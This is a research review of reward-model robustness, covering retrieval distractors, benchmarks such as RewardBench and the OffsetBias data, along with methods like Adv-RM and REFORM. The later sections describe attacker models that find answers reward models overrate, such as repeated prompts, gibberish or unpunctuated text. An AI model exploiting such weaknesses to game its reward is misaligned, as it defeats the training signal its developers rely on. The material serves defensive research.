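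Even useful documents can make small models less accurate. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B answered 19.5 per cent of 200 questions correctly without documents and 12.0 per cent with them. Telling it to use the documents only if they helped, and otherwise to rely on its own knowledge, raised the figure to only 12.5 per cent. For models of this size or smaller, documents that contained the answer turned about as many previously correct answers into wrong ones as noisy search results did. With a generator this weak, a developer cannot assume that a false claim in the document caused a wrong answer, because the extra text alone may have caused it.

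Training can also create the weakness. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's technical report on a language model, describes how the developers used synthetic questions to teach the model to handle long inputs. The answers were always in the supplied documents, and the model came to rely on documents too heavily. To measure this, the developers took factual questions and added related documents that did not contain the answers. Scores fell by 30 to 40 per cent relative to the same questions without the documents. After the developers added training examples with irrelevant context, the drop shrank to 10 per cent.

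When the document always holds the answer, a model learns to follow documents, which is the reverse of the distrust problem. But Yandex's diagnostic has no condition with a helpful document, so a model that had started to ignore all documents would also do well on it. The improvement to 10 per cent therefore does not show that the model became more selective.

Lee and colleagues guard against this in their training set, NoisyInstruct, where some examples contain only the question and others add a hint, a distractor, or both. SCOPE has no counterpart to the examples with both, which are closer to real search results, where useful and useless passages appear together.

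The training method matters as much as the data mix. With hard negatives in the prompt, Qwen3-4B averaged 24.6 before training. Training it to imitate the dataset's answers lowered the average to 16.7, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the model forgetting earlier skills. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers raised the average to 31.5, and adding a reward for identifying the helpful information while reasoning raised it to 33.4. In the SCOPE experiments, by contrast, plain imitation worked about as well against misleading text as DPO did, probably because those models imitated their own earlier answers, whereas NoisyInstruct takes its answers from an outside dataset.

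### Do reward models read the context?

These distractors can't teach a reward model anything about documents if its scores depend little on the prompt. An early benchmark, Contrast Instructions, suggested that this was common. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*. It consists of pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for in computing. For the RAM question, a reward model should score "Random Access Memory" above "Read-Only Memory". Reward models built on LLaMA-7B scored the right answer higher for 53.6 per cent of the pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 82.8 per cent for people. On ordinary preference pairs from the same four datasets, the same kind of reward model was right 75.6 per cent of the time.

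Shen and colleagues also held the answer fixed and changed the question. "Random Access Memory" should score higher under the RAM question than under the ROM question, but the reward models got such comparisons right only 49.4 per cent of the time. The training loss never compares scores across prompts, so this result is less serious than the 53.6 per cent accuracy on answers to the same question, which is the comparison the models were trained to make.

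The researchers then fine-tuned a reward model on pairs in this format and used it to train a language model. Human raters judged the language model's answers to 500 questions. Usefulness rose from 50.9 per cent with an ordinary reward model to 57.8 per cent with the new one, while factuality rose only from 49.1 to 50.0 per cent. Matching answers to questions more closely seems to have made the answers more direct without making them more accurate. The base model dates from early 2023, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

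In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model based on LLaMA-3.1-8B on a large set of conversations from Anthropic. They then tested how accurately it ranked two replies to each conversation as they removed more and more of the text, starting from the beginning. Accuracy was 72.0 per cent with the whole conversation, 71.9 with half of it removed, 68.5 with 90 per cent removed and 61.8 with 97 per cent removed.

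Dou and colleagues conclude that the reward model had learned to rely mostly on the reply, but their numbers support a weaker claim. They found that the information needed to judge a reply tends to come near the end of a conversation, which is the part they removed last, so a careful human judge might also lose little accuracy without the opening turns. The result with 97 per cent removed is stronger evidence, since almost nothing but the replies remains and the model still does much better than chance. In a few cases the researchers also edited the conversation by hand so that a good reply no longer fitted, and the reply kept a high score.

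Their remedy, AttnRM, changes the training loss instead of the data. Another language model first marks the segments of the conversation that matter for judging the reply. The new loss then favors high average attention to those segments and penalizes attention concentrated on a few words. Attention is the weight the network gives to each earlier word when it computes the score. Average accuracy on four sets of unfamiliar preference data rose from 58.8 to 60.7 per cent, a modest gain. More attention to a passage need not mean better judgement of it, since a reward model could attend closely to the museum leaflet and still treat its claims as true.

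### When the documents decide which answer is better

Reward models seem to use documents much more when their training labels depend on them. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) built training pairs for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and a language model answers from them. They took search questions with their documents, collected answers from a range of open models, and used DeepSeek-V3 to label the answers. A chosen answer addresses the question and agrees with the documents. A rejected one misses the question, or addresses it with claims that the documents do not support. For a tenth of the pairs, the researchers picked questions whose documents lacked the key passages. In these pairs, the chosen response states that the documents are insufficient, and the rejected one gives an answer anyway.

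The best scalar reward model trained on 4,000 such pairs scored 75.2 per cent on ContextualJudgeBench, a test of 2,000 pairs of answers based on documents. The best existing scalar model tested, which was trained on 80,000 general pairs, scored 59.7 per cent. The difference was greatest when the question could not be answered from the documents. The new model scored the proper refusal higher in 81.6 per cent of these cases, compared with 23.2 per cent for the existing model.

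On RAG-RewardBench, another benchmark for the same purpose, the existing models instead did better, scoring between 67 and 74 per cent, while the new ones scored between 59 and 63. When Coman and colleagues removed the documents from the test, the new models improved to between 63 and 69 per cent. They argue that the benchmark's documents are often irrelevant to its labels, and they give examples of faulty items. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if a reward model had learned to rely on any document in its prompt, because irrelevant documents would then distract it as they distract an answering model.

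In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) deliberately include distractors in their pairs. They start from 100 expert questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. Half of the prompts contain the passage that supports the answer and nine distractors, and the rest contain ten distractors. They choose distractors at random, by shared keywords or by similarity of meaning, and exclude passages from the same part of the source as the supporting one. Four language models then answer from the passages, and a judge model labels the results, which gives 1,220 pairs in which the rejected answers are the models' natural errors.

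If all ten passages are distractors, the chosen answer is always the one that declines to answer. For a question about who first reached the South Pole and when, "Roald Amundsen, in December 1911" would lose to "The passages do not say" if the passages covered only penguins and sea ice. An answer that the documents don't support is rejected even if it is true. That is sensible for legal research, where an unsupported claim is dangerous even if it is right. But such pairs are a doubtful way to improve factual robustness unless the prompt tells the model to answer only from the documents.

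Refusals are also short, which made length a surface cue again. Franzone and colleagues fine-tune language models with DPO and score an answer by the probability that the model assigns to it. On their own benchmark, they use the average log-probability per token, because a sum falls with every added word and so favors short answers. Training on the original legal pairs raised the accuracy of one model, Ministral-8B, only from 59.3 to 61.9 per cent. The team then rewrote refusals and rejected answers to match the chosen ones better in length and structure. Training on the rewritten pairs raised accuracy to 81.8 per cent, and adding general pairs from ContextualJudgeBench raised it to 84.9. Some of that gain may come from recognizing the templates behind the rewritten refusals.

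A test on American law suggests that Ministral-8B learned something more general. Before training, it almost always preferred "Yes" on yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, and it was right on only 0.3 per cent of the questions whose answer was "No". Training raised that figure to 74.2 per cent but lowered accuracy on the "Yes" questions from 100 to 60.7 per cent. Overall accuracy rose from 54.2 to 70.4 per cent. Two other models gained less than three points from the same kind of training, so the transfer is unreliable.

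### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to isolate how rejected answers written with distracting context affect a reward model, so the evidence for using them is indirect. A direct test would compare reward models trained on the same questions and chosen answers, but with rejected answers written either with or without a distractor. All the rejected answers would need to be wrong and of similar length.

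Coman and colleagues come closest, by testing whether the reward model needs to see the documents. When they hid the documents during training, accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench fell from 70–75 per cent to 52–57 per cent. But for this run they also rebuilt the pairs without requiring chosen answers to agree with the documents, so either change could have contributed to the drop. Many of the test's labels also depend on the documents, which puts any model trained without them at a disadvantage. For a question like the one about the South Pole, where the right answer does not depend on the leaflet, hiding it might do no harm.

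When Sun and colleagues replaced SCOPE's matched pairs with unmatched or random ones, misleading text overturned 23.6 per cent of Qwen3-4B's correct answers, up from 16.3 per cent. It therefore seems to help if the rejected answer is the model's own response to the distractor in that question. This may not carry over to reward models, because DPO trains the model that made the mistake, while a reward model usually has to judge other models' mistakes.

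## Does training on these pairs make a reward model more accurate?

There is a before-and-after experiment for off-topic answers and planted errors, but not for distracting context. Park and colleagues added OffsetBias to a reward model's training data, and the model's accuracy rose on most of their tests. It is harder to say what the model got better at, because at least three separate abilities can raise its accuracy on such tests.

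A question about who led the first party to reach the South Pole can illustrate three abilities in a reward model. The model stays on topic if it scores a plain answer naming Amundsen above a polished account of the second party. It knows the fact if it scores "Roald Amundsen" above "Robert Scott" when the answers differ only in the name. It resists style if it knows the fact and still scores the plain Amundsen answer above a long, confident answer naming Scott.

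### Adding OffsetBias to an existing reward model

Park and colleagues started from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. Training a finished reward model on new data can make it forget what it learned earlier, so they trained a second one from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. It saw 80,000 pairs, of which about 71,500 came from FsfairX's own training data and 8,500 from OffsetBias. They then merged the two networks by spherical linear interpolation, which moves along an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. They stopped halfway, where the merged weights are

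$$w = \frac{w_1 + w_2}{2\cos(\theta/2)}$$

and $\theta$ is the angle between the two sets. This is the ordinary average, scaled up to restore the length that averaging loses.

The team tested the result on RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs from 2024 on which guessing scores 50 per cent.

| Part of RewardBench | Pairs | FsfairX | With OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 99.4 | 97.2 |
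| Chat Hard | 456 | 65.1 | 80.7 |
| Safety | 740 | 87.8 | 89.0 |
| Reasoning | 1,968 | 86.4 | 90.6 |
| Average | 3,522 | 85.8 | 89.8 |

The gain in Chat Hard is about 71 pairs and the loss in Chat is about eight. The rise in Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, is more interesting because few pairs in OffsetBias resemble the ones in that category.

Park and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on the same 71,500 older pairs without OffsetBias and then merged in the same way. They took the merging method from a paper on the benefits of averaging reward models' weights, so merging alone may have produced part of the improvement. It is very unlikely to have produced all of a 15-point jump in one part of the benchmark, but it could easily account for a point or two elsewhere.

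### Eighty hand-picked items

EvalBiasBench tests particular biases with 80 items that the team wrote, edited or took from existing tests. In each item, the wrong answer has a feature that judges tend to overrate. The published percentages count every item twice, once in each order of the answers, but order makes no difference to a scalar reward model, so its results rest on only 80 distinct comparisons.

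| Bias type | What makes the wrong answer attractive | Items | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | It is much longer | 17 | 7 (41.2%) | 14 (82.4%) |
| Concreteness | It has figures, cited sources or technical terms | 14 | 14 (100%) | 13 (92.9%) |
| Empty reference | It invents a text that the user forgot to supply | 13 | 7 (53.8%) | 6 (46.2%) |
| Content continuation | It continues the supplied text | 12 | 11 (91.7%) | 12 (100%) |
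| Nested instruction | It answers a question inside the supplied text | 12 | 7 (58.3%) | 10 (83.3%) |
| Familiar knowledge | It gives a well-known fact or idiom that doesn't fit | 12 | 11 (91.7%) | 7 (58.3%) |
| Total | | 80 | 57 (71.3%) | 62 (77.5%) |

The length result is probably real. If each of the seven items that changed was equally likely to get better or worse, all seven would change in the same direction only once in 64 times. The fall in familiar knowledge is weak evidence of harm, because it rests on four items, which would all change in the same direction once in eight times. It is still surprising, because the off-topic recipe produces exactly this sort of pair (the "bigger fish to fry" question is one), so one would expect an improvement.

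Park and colleagues also trained a judge with and without OffsetBias. Adding the data raised its total score from 66.3 to 85.0 per cent, with gains on all six bias types. On empty references, the judge improved from 34.6 to 92.3 per cent, while the reward model got one fewer item right. The two models work differently and also started from different training data, so the contrast can't be attributed to one cause. It is still a good reason not to use the judge's results to predict how reward models will perform. A later benchmark for judges, in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), samples 500 items for each bias type, which would settle questions that 12 items can't.

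### What each recipe contributes

Only the judge experiment tests the two recipes separately. The team retrained the judge once without the off-topic pairs and once without the erroneous ones. They tested it on LLMBar, on HHH Alignment (221 comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and on human and GPT-4 verdicts from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chatbots. The table gives accuracy over all verdicts. Its first row is calculated from the scores Park and colleagues report for each part of the three tests.

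| Added to the base data | LLMBar | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.1 | 84.6 | 76.2 |
| Off-topic pairs only | 77.6 | 83.3 | 77.1 |
| Erroneous pairs only | 67.2 | 88.5 | 80.1 |
| Both | 81.4 | 88.7 | 80.5 |

The two recipes improve results on different tests. Off-topic pairs raise the LLMBar score by more than eight points and leave the other scores roughly unchanged. Erroneous pairs don't improve the LLMBar score on their own, but they account for nearly all of the gain on HHH Alignment and MT-Bench. Park and colleagues similarly conclude that the off-topic recipe matters mostly for adversarial cases and the erroneous one more widely, but comparison with the base data shows a sharper split than they describe.

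Adding both recipes also raised the share of cases in which the judge kept the same verdict after the answers swapped places, from 79.5 to 89.0 per cent.

### The same recipe in training and test

The off-topic recipe helps on LLMBar, the benchmark it was taken from. Park and colleagues say this similarity is the likely reason for the drop when they leave the off-topic pairs out. On the 92 LLMBar pairs built with the prompt they reused, training on OffsetBias raised the judge's accuracy from 73.4 to 91.8 per cent.

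Accuracy also rose on the 134 off-topic pairs found by search, from 64.2 to 81.0 per cent, and on the handwritten pairs, from 57.6 to 71.7. But it rose only from 59.6 to 60.6 on the pairs made by asking GPT-4 for unhelpful answers. That is odd, because those pairs most resemble the erroneous answers in OffsetBias.

The overlap also affects the reward model's main result. RewardBench included all 419 LLMBar pairs in Chat Hard, where they make up 92 per cent of the 456 pairs. The rejected answer is therefore off-topic in about half of Chat Hard's pairs, and a fifth of the pairs come from the same prompt that OffsetBias reuses. The jump from 65.1 to 80.7 is good evidence that a reward model can learn to reject off-topic answers, but much weaker evidence that it can learn to reject wrong answers in general.

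Training data may also contain questions from the benchmark, which is a separate concern from the two using the same method to build pairs. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a training collection of 81,973 pairs that includes all of OffsetBias. The maintainers of RewardBench warned that about 5,000 prompts in another part of the collection seemed to overlap with the benchmark. Removing those pairs raised the average score of the 8-billion-parameter model from 92.5 to 93.1 per cent, so memorized questions don't explain its success.

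That model also shows the pattern in Park and colleagues' results. With the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, training on an older collection of 700,000 pairs gave 67.3 per cent on Chat Hard and 98.0 on Chat, while training on the Skywork collection gave 87.3 and 95.8. Liu and colleagues never trained on the Skywork collection without OffsetBias, so it is unknown how much of the difference OffsetBias caused. An unfiltered version with 378,000 pairs, where OffsetBias would make up only about 2 per cent, still gave 84.5 on Chat Hard. Either a small amount of OffsetBias is enough or other parts of the collection account for much of the gain.

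### One right answer among four

RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, is a broader test. Apart from one special group, each question comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the correct one highest. Random guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. This format is harder than comparing pairs. A reward model that chooses correctly in 90 per cent of pairs would find the right answer among four only about 73 per cent of the time, if its mistakes were independent. About 70 per cent of the 1,865 prompts are questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier tests.

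The overall score is the plain average of six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Prefer an accurate answer to ones with factual errors, some planted and some natural |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Notice whether an answer obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | Find the correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | Prefer the right response to a request that may be harmful |
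| Focus | 495 | Prefer an answer to the question asked over answers to altered versions of it |
| Ties | 102 | Score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strong preferences among the correct ones |

A Ties question might be to name one member of the first party to reach the South Pole, and any of five names would be correct. The Focus domain follows LLMBar's method. In one example, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The three rejected answers are competent but discuss its diplomatic effects, its environmental effects and the shift in American public opinion.

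The highest score in Malik and colleagues' table is 84.1, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a later model from the Skywork series. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still placed it first on the leaderboard in March, and in June *Skill-RM* (2026) listed 84.1 as the best score among the trained reward models it compared. The leaderboard does not cover every published system, so an unlisted one may well have scored higher.

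The domain scores are more informative than the total. The leading model scores 98.4 per cent on Focus, 84.6 on Factuality and 66.3 on precise instruction following. In *BiArbiter* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scores 95.6 on Focus and 44.4 on precise instruction following. Good reward models now almost always detect an answer written for a different question, but they often fail to detect that an on-topic answer breaks an instruction.

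### Two training mixtures compared

Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models, varying the base model, the training settings and the data. They used two datasets, the Skywork collection and the Tulu preference mixture, which has about 270,000 pairs in which GPT-4o judged answers from many models. The table shows the best run for each combination.

| Base model | Focus: Tulu / Skywork | Safety: Tulu / Skywork | Factuality: Tulu / Skywork |
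|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B, fine-tuned | 71.3 / 93.7 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 74.3 / 62.9 |
| Tulu 8B, after DPO | 72.3 / 89.3 | 81.3 / 90.4 | 72.6 / 63.2 |
| Tulu 8B, after reinforcement learning | 72.5 / 86.3 | 81.8 / 89.3 | 72.4 / 60.2 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 76.0 / 83.4 | 78.4 / 83.6 | 69.1 / 60.6 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 76.2 / 92.3 | 86.7 / 92.0 | 75.4 / 62.5 |

Across all fifteen comparisons, Skywork data helps with focus and safety, and Tulu data helps with factuality. Training on both kept most of each advantage, with scores between 73.3 and 76.4 per cent on Factuality and between 81.4 and 90.7 per cent on Focus.

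OffsetBias may have contributed to the Focus scores, since Focus uses the kind of wrong answer found in its off-topic pairs. But those pairs make up less than 4 per cent of the Skywork collection. Nearly three-quarters of the collection comes from Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets, and about half of the Magpie pairs are mathematics. The collection also contains 6,709 pairs from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, which is a more obvious source of the Safety gain. The two mixtures differ in size, questions, answer writers and labellers, and no run changes only one of these.

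### Jargon and vagueness survive

If the OffsetBias pairs taught reward models not to be misled by style in general, models trained on the Skywork collection should resist styles they weren't trained against. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four such models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones).

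For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites cancels any general effect of GPT-4o's editing. Three people judged each pair, and their majority judgment served as the standard. For vagueness, the three judges were the researchers themselves, because the questions required expertise.

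The reward models chose the jargon-heavy version 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.9 per cent for people. They chose the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33.7 per cent for people. They chose the vaguer answer in about 61 per cent of pairs. On both jargon and vagueness, their choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. They also chose the version with lists 89.5 per cent of the time, but people mostly agreed with that choice.

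The training data contained only mild versions of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues' table shows that people labelled only 17 per cent of the collection, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these labels as human preferences. Another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the Magpie pairs, so some of the preference for jargon may have come from its scores.

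To fix the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues created more misleading rejected answers. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one, and fine-tuned the models on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Feature | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
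|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. The models had not overrated structure or flattery to begin with, so training made them value these features less than people do. Park and colleagues warned that their own data might create this opposite bias.

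Targeted pairs work on the style they target, but the OffsetBias pairs did not protect against two styles they did not target. The study has no comparison model trained on the rest of the collection, so the four models might have been even worse without OffsetBias.

RM-Bench results support the same conclusion. *RightDiff* (2026) explains that the benchmark tests whether reward models detect small errors in content and whether style biases their scores. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the wrong answer does in Hard ones, and the styles match in Normal ones. The table combines RM-Bench scores from *Patterning in Practice* with Chat Hard scores from Liu and colleagues.

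| Reward model | Chat Hard | RM-Bench Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma-2-27B, v0.2 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B, v0.2 | 88.4 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 87.1 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| InternLM2-20B | 76.5 | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 |

The four models perform about equally well when styles match. When the wrong answer looks better, their Chat Hard ranking reverses. The model with the highest Chat Hard score drops below chance, and the one with the lowest does best, so Chat Hard doesn't measure resistance to style in general. Reward models can overcome this weakness, though, as Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B reaches 86.5 per cent on the Hard comparisons.

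### Do these pairs teach facts?

There is less reason to expect a gain here. Only one of the five error types in OffsetBias is a false fact. If the types are about equally common, about 1,100 of its pairs contain one, which is just over 1 per cent of the Skywork collection. Training on a planted error about where kookaburras live cannot teach a reward model who reached the South Pole first. At best, it trains the model to use facts its base model has already learned.

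On the Factuality test, all five base models in Malik and colleagues' comparison scored 60 to 63 per cent after training on Skywork data, 8.5 to 12.9 points lower than the same models trained on Tulu data. But GPT-4o labelled the Tulu pairs, and it also helped decide which test answers counted as accurate, though Claude had to agree. Part of the Tulu advantage may therefore come from models learning to agree with GPT-4o, even where it is wrong.

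The size of the gap also depends on how long training lasts. In one set of runs with the same base model and learning rate, Tulu data led on Factuality by 7.4 points after one pass through the data, by 11.4 after two and by only 1.9 after three. (The column headings for these runs are evidently out of order, but the two-pass scores match those in the main results.)

A larger base model improves Factuality more reliably. When trained on both mixtures, moving from Llama 8B Instruct to the 70B version raised Factuality from 74.3 to 81.3 per cent but lowered Focus from 90.7 to 86.5. The Tulu models changed in the same way, from 73.3 to 80.8 on Factuality and from 88.9 to 77.8 on Focus. Malik and colleagues tuned the larger models less thoroughly, which could explain the losses on Focus, but Factuality rose despite the lighter tuning.

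## What if the rejected answers are found by attacking the reward model?

Anyone who writes misleading answers has to guess what will mislead a reward model. OffsetBias targeted several weaknesses, but models trained on data that included it still overrated jargon and vagueness. The alternative is to search for answers that a particular reward model overrates and use those as the rejected answers, so that the training pairs target the model's actual errors. Labeling these answers is hard because a high score is not evidence that an answer is bad, so that evidence has to come from another source.

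### An attacker and two reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, get the evidence from another reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model, the attacker, to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a comparison model scores low. They rescale both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then reward the attacker as follows:

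$$\text{attacker's reward} = \begin{cases} R_{\text{target}} - \lambda R_{\text{comparison}} & \text{if } R_{\text{target}} > T \\ R_{\text{target}} - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that an answer below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because two models can both score an answer far above average but by different amounts. The weight $\lambda$ makes a low comparison score count for much more than a high target score. The team tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$.

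With a weight that large, once an answer is over the threshold, the attacker's objective depends almost entirely on how low the comparison model scores it, so "disagreement" is a poor description of what the attacker maximizes. Suppose the two models' scores for ordinary answers have a correlation of 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 10. Then $R_{\text{target}} - 10R_{\text{comparison}}$ has a correlation of 0.998 with $-R_{\text{comparison}}$. The team's ablations support this. By their strict measure, the full attack succeeded 92.9 per cent of the time, and the version with equal weights succeeded 16.4 per cent of the time. The attack never succeeded without the threshold, presumably because the attacker could then write answers that both models scored low.

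The researchers collect the answers that the attacker writes during its training. They keep an answer if it clears the threshold and its value of $R_{\text{target}} - \lambda R_{\text{comparison}}$ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for ordinary answers. Each kept answer becomes the rejected answer in a new pair, and an ordinary answer with an above-average target score becomes the chosen one. The researchers add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and repeat the process on the new model. They stop after two rounds because the attack no longer works.

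### How often the attack works

In a controlled test, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled all the training data. The target and comparison models had 8 billion parameters and differed only in the random order of their training data. An attack counted as a strict success if the target model scored the answer above average and the 70-billion-parameter model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts. TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, never succeeded, and a policy trained for too long against the reward model succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time.

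Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models and had people and two language models judge the results. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Answers that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 | Repetitions of the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 83 | 71 | 24 | Long text with gibberish in the middle |
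| Nemotron-4-340B | 79 | 76 | 82 | Text without punctuation |

The team did not retrain these three models, so there are no matching figures after retraining. The model that withstood the attack after two rounds was smaller, with 8 billion parameters, and was trained on a public preference dataset. Its resistance also applies only to this kind of attacker. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) let their search produce text that was not natural language. The search found strings that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, scored above GPT-5's answers 97.6 to 100 per cent of the time.

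### What the retrained model is good for

The main benefit appeared in reinforcement learning, where policies trained against the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. In the controlled test, their peak quality was only slightly higher, and the advantage was mostly that quality did not collapse afterwards. Using random answers to other prompts as extra comparisons takes less compute and also did well, though training was less stable.

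Accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed, with the RewardBench average rising from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent. Chat Hard rose from 61.2 to 64.0 per cent, a gain of about 13 pairs, while Chat lost about four. OffsetBias brought a much larger gain on Chat Hard, but its pairs, unlike the attack answers, resemble those in the test.

Training on more than about 1,000 attack pairs made the resulting policies worse, which the team attributes to the attack answers being too similar. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Its adversarially trained reward models produced policies that drifted less from their starting point and that a language model judge preferred. But high-strength training gave no significant improvement over medium strength, and it left the reward model with a higher loss on held-out data than no adversarial training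 did. Two rounds of Adv-RM also triple the compute needed for the whole process, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

### Steering an answer word by word

REFORM, the method in Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), labels each answer by which language model wrote it instead of using a comparison model. Bad answers come from a model trained on preference data with the labels swapped, so it tends to write what people rejected. At each step, the reward model scores the unfinished answer with each of that model's five most likely next tokens added. REFORM adjusts these scores to favor likely words and keep the text readable, then adds the token with the highest score.

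The same procedure also runs in reverse to find good answers that the reward model underrates. An ordinary, well-behaved language model proposes the tokens, and the procedure picks the lowest-scoring one at each step. In the paper's example, a sensible warning in response to a request for help making a bomb loses reward because it puts "DANGEROUS" and "BOMB" in capitals.

REFORM alters answers only in the 5 per cent of training pairs on which the reward model already has the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that these pairs influence training most. An altered answer counts as a failure if it changes which answer in the pair scores higher. REFORM then adds the good answers that scored too low to the training data as chosen answers, adds the bad ones that scored too high as rejected answers, and retrains the reward model from scratch.

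The experiments use two safety datasets. Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data grew from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, and PKU BeaverTails from 73,907 to 81,297. Both increases are almost exactly 10 per cent, or two new pairs for every pair selected. This is puzzling because the filter should have removed some of the new pairs, and the search did not always find an overrated bad answer. Allowing ten candidate tokens instead of five found more overrated bad answers but made the text less readable.

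On 512 unaltered test pairs from each dataset, accuracy fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on one and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on the other, net losses of three and nine pairs. Retraining from scratch was essential, because when Pathmanathan and Huang instead fine-tuned the finished BeaverTails reward model on the failures alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5 per cent, barely better than guessing.

To measure robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had another model pad the preferred test answers, or capitalize, repeat or misspell the harmful words in them, and recorded how far accuracy fell. Their 2026 workshop version reports an average improvement of 35 to 45 per cent across a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Only on capitalized words did the retrained models do slightly worse. Language models tuned with the corrected reward, by best-of-16 sampling, reinforcement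 learning or DPO, were slightly less harmful according to Gemini and about as readable as before.

The search also found that the Qwen reward model, unlike the Mistral one, was vulnerable to multilingual text. Someone writing a fixed list of error types could easily have missed this.

### Odd answers and plausible errors

A written error like the Scott answer is a plausible mistake, but a given reward model may already score it below the Amundsen answer, in which case training on it teaches the model little. An answer found by attacking the model is sure to exploit a real weakness, but it may just be the South Pole question repeated three times, and the model can learn to reject that without knowing any polar history.

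A rejected answer found by attacking the reward model may not be false. For example, "roald amundsen led the first party it got there in december 1911" is correct but has no punctuation. Using it as a rejected answer trains the reward model to penalize missing punctuation. That is reasonable if the chosen answer is also correct and much better written, but it doesn't improve factual robustness. Adv-RM always puts the odd answer in the rejected slot, so a model can fit the new pairs by penalizing oddness in general. REFORM also puts some odd answers in the chosen slot, which should weaken that shortcut.

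*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes much the same trade-off for models that score reasoning steps. Wrong steps borrowed from other problems are too easy, synthetic changes leave artifacts a model can exploit, and adversarial steps written by a model need extra generation and filtering or human checks.

Search can also find weaknesses that appear in fluent answers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and uses edited versions to test what drives the scores. It identifies six suspect features, including needless elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Fine-tuning on data built from these features improved three reward models on two tests of such biases. These features concern style, though, and an answer without prestigious-sounding language can still wrongly name Scott.

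### When two reward models agree on a falsehood

Adv-RM assumes that an answer is bad if the target scores it highly and the comparison model does not. The invented scores below show cases where this assumption fails. They use $\lambda = 10$ and an average score of 0. With the correlation of 0.8 assumed earlier, an answer needs about 18 in the last column to pass the filter.

| Answer | Target | Comparison | Target − 10 × comparison |
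|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Amundsen answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| The question copied out three times | 1 | −3 | 31 |
| Correct answer in Norwegian | 1 | −2 | 21 |
| Long Scott answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | −7.2 |

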